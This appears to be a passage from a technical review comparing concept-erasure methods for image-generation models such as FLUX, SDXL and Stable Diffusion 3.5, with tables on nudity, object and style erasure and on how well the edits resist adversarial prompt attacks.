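*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from RECE's developers) tests five existing methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1 Schnell. Its own method, also called GRACE, finds the main directions in which a layer's features vary when the model draws the target. It then trains small adapters and penalises any change outside those directions. In FLUX, the adapters sit in the layers where image and text tokens attend to each other. A gate activates each adapter only when the features respond strongly in the target's directions, so the adapters must remain separate modules.

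All the figures are for nudity erasure on ordinary prompts. The first three numeric columns show the share of unsafe pictures, and the last three show the FID against the unedited model's pictures. SPEED edits weights under constraints that protect other concepts, and Co-Erasing trains on pictures of the target as well as text.

| Method | Unsafe: Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Unsafe: SDXL | Unsafe: FLUX | FID: Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FID: SDXL | FID: FLUX |
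|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8% | 31.6% | 30.0% | – | – | – |
| ESD | 24.3% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 25.68 | 21.41 | 18.73 |
| MACE | 13.2% | 11.7% | 15.5% | 30.71 | 24.84 | 21.62 |
| Co-Erasing | 9.6% | 13.2% | 16.3% | 31.22 | 26.68 | 22.37 |
| SPEED | 21.4% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 18.70 | 16.32 | 14.84 |
| SPM | 19.1% | 15.3% | 18.3% | 17.82 | 16.81 | 14.51 |
| GRACE | 11.1% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 16.57 | 16.04 | 14.93 |

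All six methods erased proportionally less on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and less again on FLUX. ESD left 55% of the original nudity rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 63% on SDXL and 76% on FLUX, while MACE left 30%, 37% and 52%. FID fell in the same order for every method. FID values from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the edits changed the newer models less. *FlowErase-RL* reports a similar result for ESD on FLUX, with 70% of detections remaining, so two groups found that ESD removes only about a quarter to a third of the nudity from this model.

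The ranking of the methods was fairly stable. MACE erased more than ESD on all three models but also changed ordinary pictures more. SPM also erased more than ESD, with a lower FID. In the SEE benchmark on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPM had come last on both erasure and preservation, although SEE tests objects, not nudity.

Gong and colleagues did not run adversarial tests on these three models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Ring-A-Bell attack never restored nudity after GRACE had erased it, but an embedding search did in 41.5% of attempts. The clean-prompt rates in the table therefore don't show how well any of the methods would resist an embedding search on FLUX.

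### Weight alignment when the text keeps changing

UCE's calculation assumes that W_k and W_v in every layer multiply the text encoder's output. This is true in SDXL, although Novello and Tonello found UCE weak there. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attention layers also compute keys and values from the text tokens, but after the first layer those tokens contain information from the image. They therefore change with each image and denoising step, so later layers have no fixed embedding of the target concept for UCE to use in its calculation.

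Kumar and colleagues nevertheless applied UCE's formula to the key and value matrices of every attention layer, with the empty prompt as the anchor, and they describe no adjustment for the changing text embeddings. They did adjust LocoEdit, a closed-form method that edits only the layers most important to a concept, because its usual way of finding those layers assumes fixed embeddings. Instead, they disabled the keys and values of three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX.

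Their own method, BLOCK, edits the place where the text enters. A projection layer converts the text encoder's output to the size that the transformer needs, and no text embedding has changed before this point. BLOCK first replaces the layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  y = W_dec z + b_dec

There are 16 times as many features as numbers in the input x, but TopK keeps only the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature adds its own column of W_dec to the output, scaled by its activation. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features active for the concept's tokens and pairs each with a feature active for the empty prompt. It then overwrites the concept feature's column with a rescaled copy of its partner's. For example, if the target activates a feature at 2.0 and the empty prompt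 activates its partner at 0.5, the new column is a quarter of the partner's, so at an activation of 2.0 it contributes what the partner contributes for the empty prompt.

BLOCK is therefore still a weight-alignment method, since the target's text produces the anchor's output, but it works on features instead of whole embeddings. Any other concept that uses an overwritten feature will change too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also pass a summary of the prompt through a separate small network, and Kumar and colleagues had to edit this path as well.

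The tests covered the erasure of 20 objects and ten styles. A vision-language model classified the pictures because the benchmark's own style classifier had been trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recognised only 2% to 6% of the styles in pictures from newer models.

| Model and method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | Erased style recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
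| Stable Diffusion 3.5, original | 94.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| LocoEdit | 62.1% | 85.8% | 58.5% |
| UCE | 15.6% | 82.2% | 38.2% |
| BLOCK | 32.0% | 93.0% | 30.4% |
| FLUX, original | 95.3% | 95.3% | 31.8% |
| LocoEdit | 64.3% | 91.2% | 33.6% |
| UCE | 12.6% | 82.3% | 32.6% |
| BLOCK | 6.8% | 96.6% | 11.4% |

UCE erased objects fairly well on both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it did so better than BLOCK. It had no effect on styles in FLUX. Kumar and colleagues report that 67.43% of pictures lacked the erased style after editing, but the unedited model already failed to draw a recognisable style in 68.2%.

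AGE, which fine-tunes the model towards an automatically chosen anchor, did worse than UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5. AGE left the erased object recognisable in 39.3% of pictures and other objects recognisable in 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

UCE damaged other images more on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When used to erase nudity from FLUX, it cut detections on I2P from 605 to 173 but raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71. In the PARSE comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it raised FID by only 0.3. BLOCK reached 153 detections on FLUX with an FID of 22.78.

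The changing text embeddings may contribute to this damage, but they can't be the whole cause. Kumar and colleagues also tested Infinity, a non-diffusion image model that receives fixed text embeddings through cross-attention. UCE's assumption holds for Infinity, but UCE still reduced recognition of other objects from 96.4% to 69.4% on the larger version of the model.

Under UnlearnDiffAtk, UCE lowered the attack success rate only from 63.74% to 52.76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 29.19% to 26.11% on FLUX. BLOCK lowered it to 34.69% and 12.32%. All four attacks in the study produce text, so BLOCK's resistance to embedding searches is unknown. The original FLUX weights are public, and anyone who has them can undo BLOCK's edit by putting the old layer back, although Kumar and colleagues describe the edit as persistent even for people with the weights because detaching the transcoder would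 leave the model without a layer it needs.

### Several text encoders

AdvUnlearn succeeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in large part because every prompt passes through a single text encoder. Kumar and colleagues rule out Safe-CLIP, which retrains CLIP to redirect unsafe prompts, because newer models also use T5, and AdvUnlearn has the same problem. In FLUX, CLIP supplies only the summary of the prompt, while T5 supplies the embedding of each token. Editing CLIP would leave T5's embeddings unchanged, so AdvUnlearn is unlikely to transfer to FLUX as easily as it did between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

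A developer could train all the encoders together, or search for embeddings at the transformer's input and train the transformer against them, much as STEREO trains the U-Net. Either would take a lot of compute, because FLUX has 12 billion parameters and each step of such a search has to run through the whole model.

### Negative guidance without diffusion

An autoregressive image model cuts a picture into a sequence of visual tokens and predicts them one by one, as a language model predicts words. It has no noise or velocity to predict. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, apply negative guidance to the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. With s for the original model's logits and x_<k for the tokens generated so far, the target is

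s_target = s(x_<k) − η [s(x_<k, c) − s(x_<k)]

The edited model learns to match the resulting probabilities at every position of a sequence that the original model generated for the concept. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, subtracting them divides probabilities:

p_target ∝ p(token) × [p(token) / p(token | c)]^η

Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD from this same ratio, which is applied here to the next token. Suppose the original model gives red, grey and blue tokens probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% without a prompt, and 80%, 10% and 10% when prompted with the name of a red brand. At η = 1, the target probabilities are 1.4%, 72.5% and 26.1%. At η = 2, they are 0.1%, 82.2% and 17.7%. Raising η to 2 removes hardly any more red, but it shifts probability from blue to grey, although neither colour is related to the brand.

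Both predictions must use the same earlier tokens. When Shakibania and colleagues let the prompted and unprompted models generate separate sequences, the sequences soon diverged, and training on the difference ruined the model's images before it erased the concept.

They tested three autoregressive models on nudity, using a fixed set of Ring-A-Bell prompts:

| Model | Nudity detected, original | After Obliviate | FID, original | FID after Obliviate |
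|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 91.58% | 3.15% | 14.24 | 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | 82.10% | 11.57% | 12.14 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | 55.79% | 1.05% | 12.39 | 12.31 |

Violent imagery proved much harder to erase. Detections fell from 87.65% to 39.06% on Liquid and only from 94.74% to 77.83% on Janus-Pro.

ESD's trade-off between erasure and preservation reappeared most clearly in Emu3-Gen. Raising η from 1 to 2 lowered the rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 11.57% to 5.26% but raised FID from 15.33 to 25.62. On Liquid, raising η from 1 to 4 increased FID only from 14.72 to 16.48, but the rate on those prompts rose from 1.05% to 4.21%. Janus-Pro's FID showed no consistent trend between η = 1 and η = 12. The value of η that suits one model is therefore a poor guide to the value that suits another.

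The wording of the target also affected how well erasure worked. For nudity on Emu3-Gen, replacing a short prompt with a fuller description cut the average detection rate from 27.78% to 4.76%. But for the Coca-Cola logo, the brand remained in 4.14% of pictures when the target was its plain name and in 91.19% when it was a detailed description.

### Which rankings have been repeated

Several findings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 have held on at least one newer model. MACE still erases more nudity than ESD, ESD still becomes less effective when erasing many concepts, and UCE still does little to resist searches for prompts that bring back erased concepts. Bui and colleagues also found that AGE outperformed ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1, though by a smaller margin than on 1.4. UCE preserved ordinary pictures well on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that finding did not carry over.

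None of these five studies ran ESD and UCE on the same newer model. EraseAnything was tested beside each of them on FLUX, but the results are too weakly linked to support an indirect ranking. On the I2P prompts, UCE left fewer detections than EraseAnything in Kumar and colleagues' test (173 against 199), and ESD left more in *FlowErase-RL* (419 against 360). That would put UCE ahead of ESD on nudity, the reverse of the order that UCE's developers found on Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the two studies used different versions of FLUX, and EraseAnything left 33% of the original detections in one and 60% in the other.

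The studies also include no adversarially trained method among their baselines. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' test of AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which still has a U-Net and a single text encoder. The studies therefore don't test whether, on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, AdvUnlearn would keep its lead over ESD under prompt searches, or STEREO its lead over AdvUnlearn under embedding searches. They also don't test whether the edits remove a concept or only avoid it, since none of them had an edited FLUX model finish a partly generated picture or generate one from a learned embedding.
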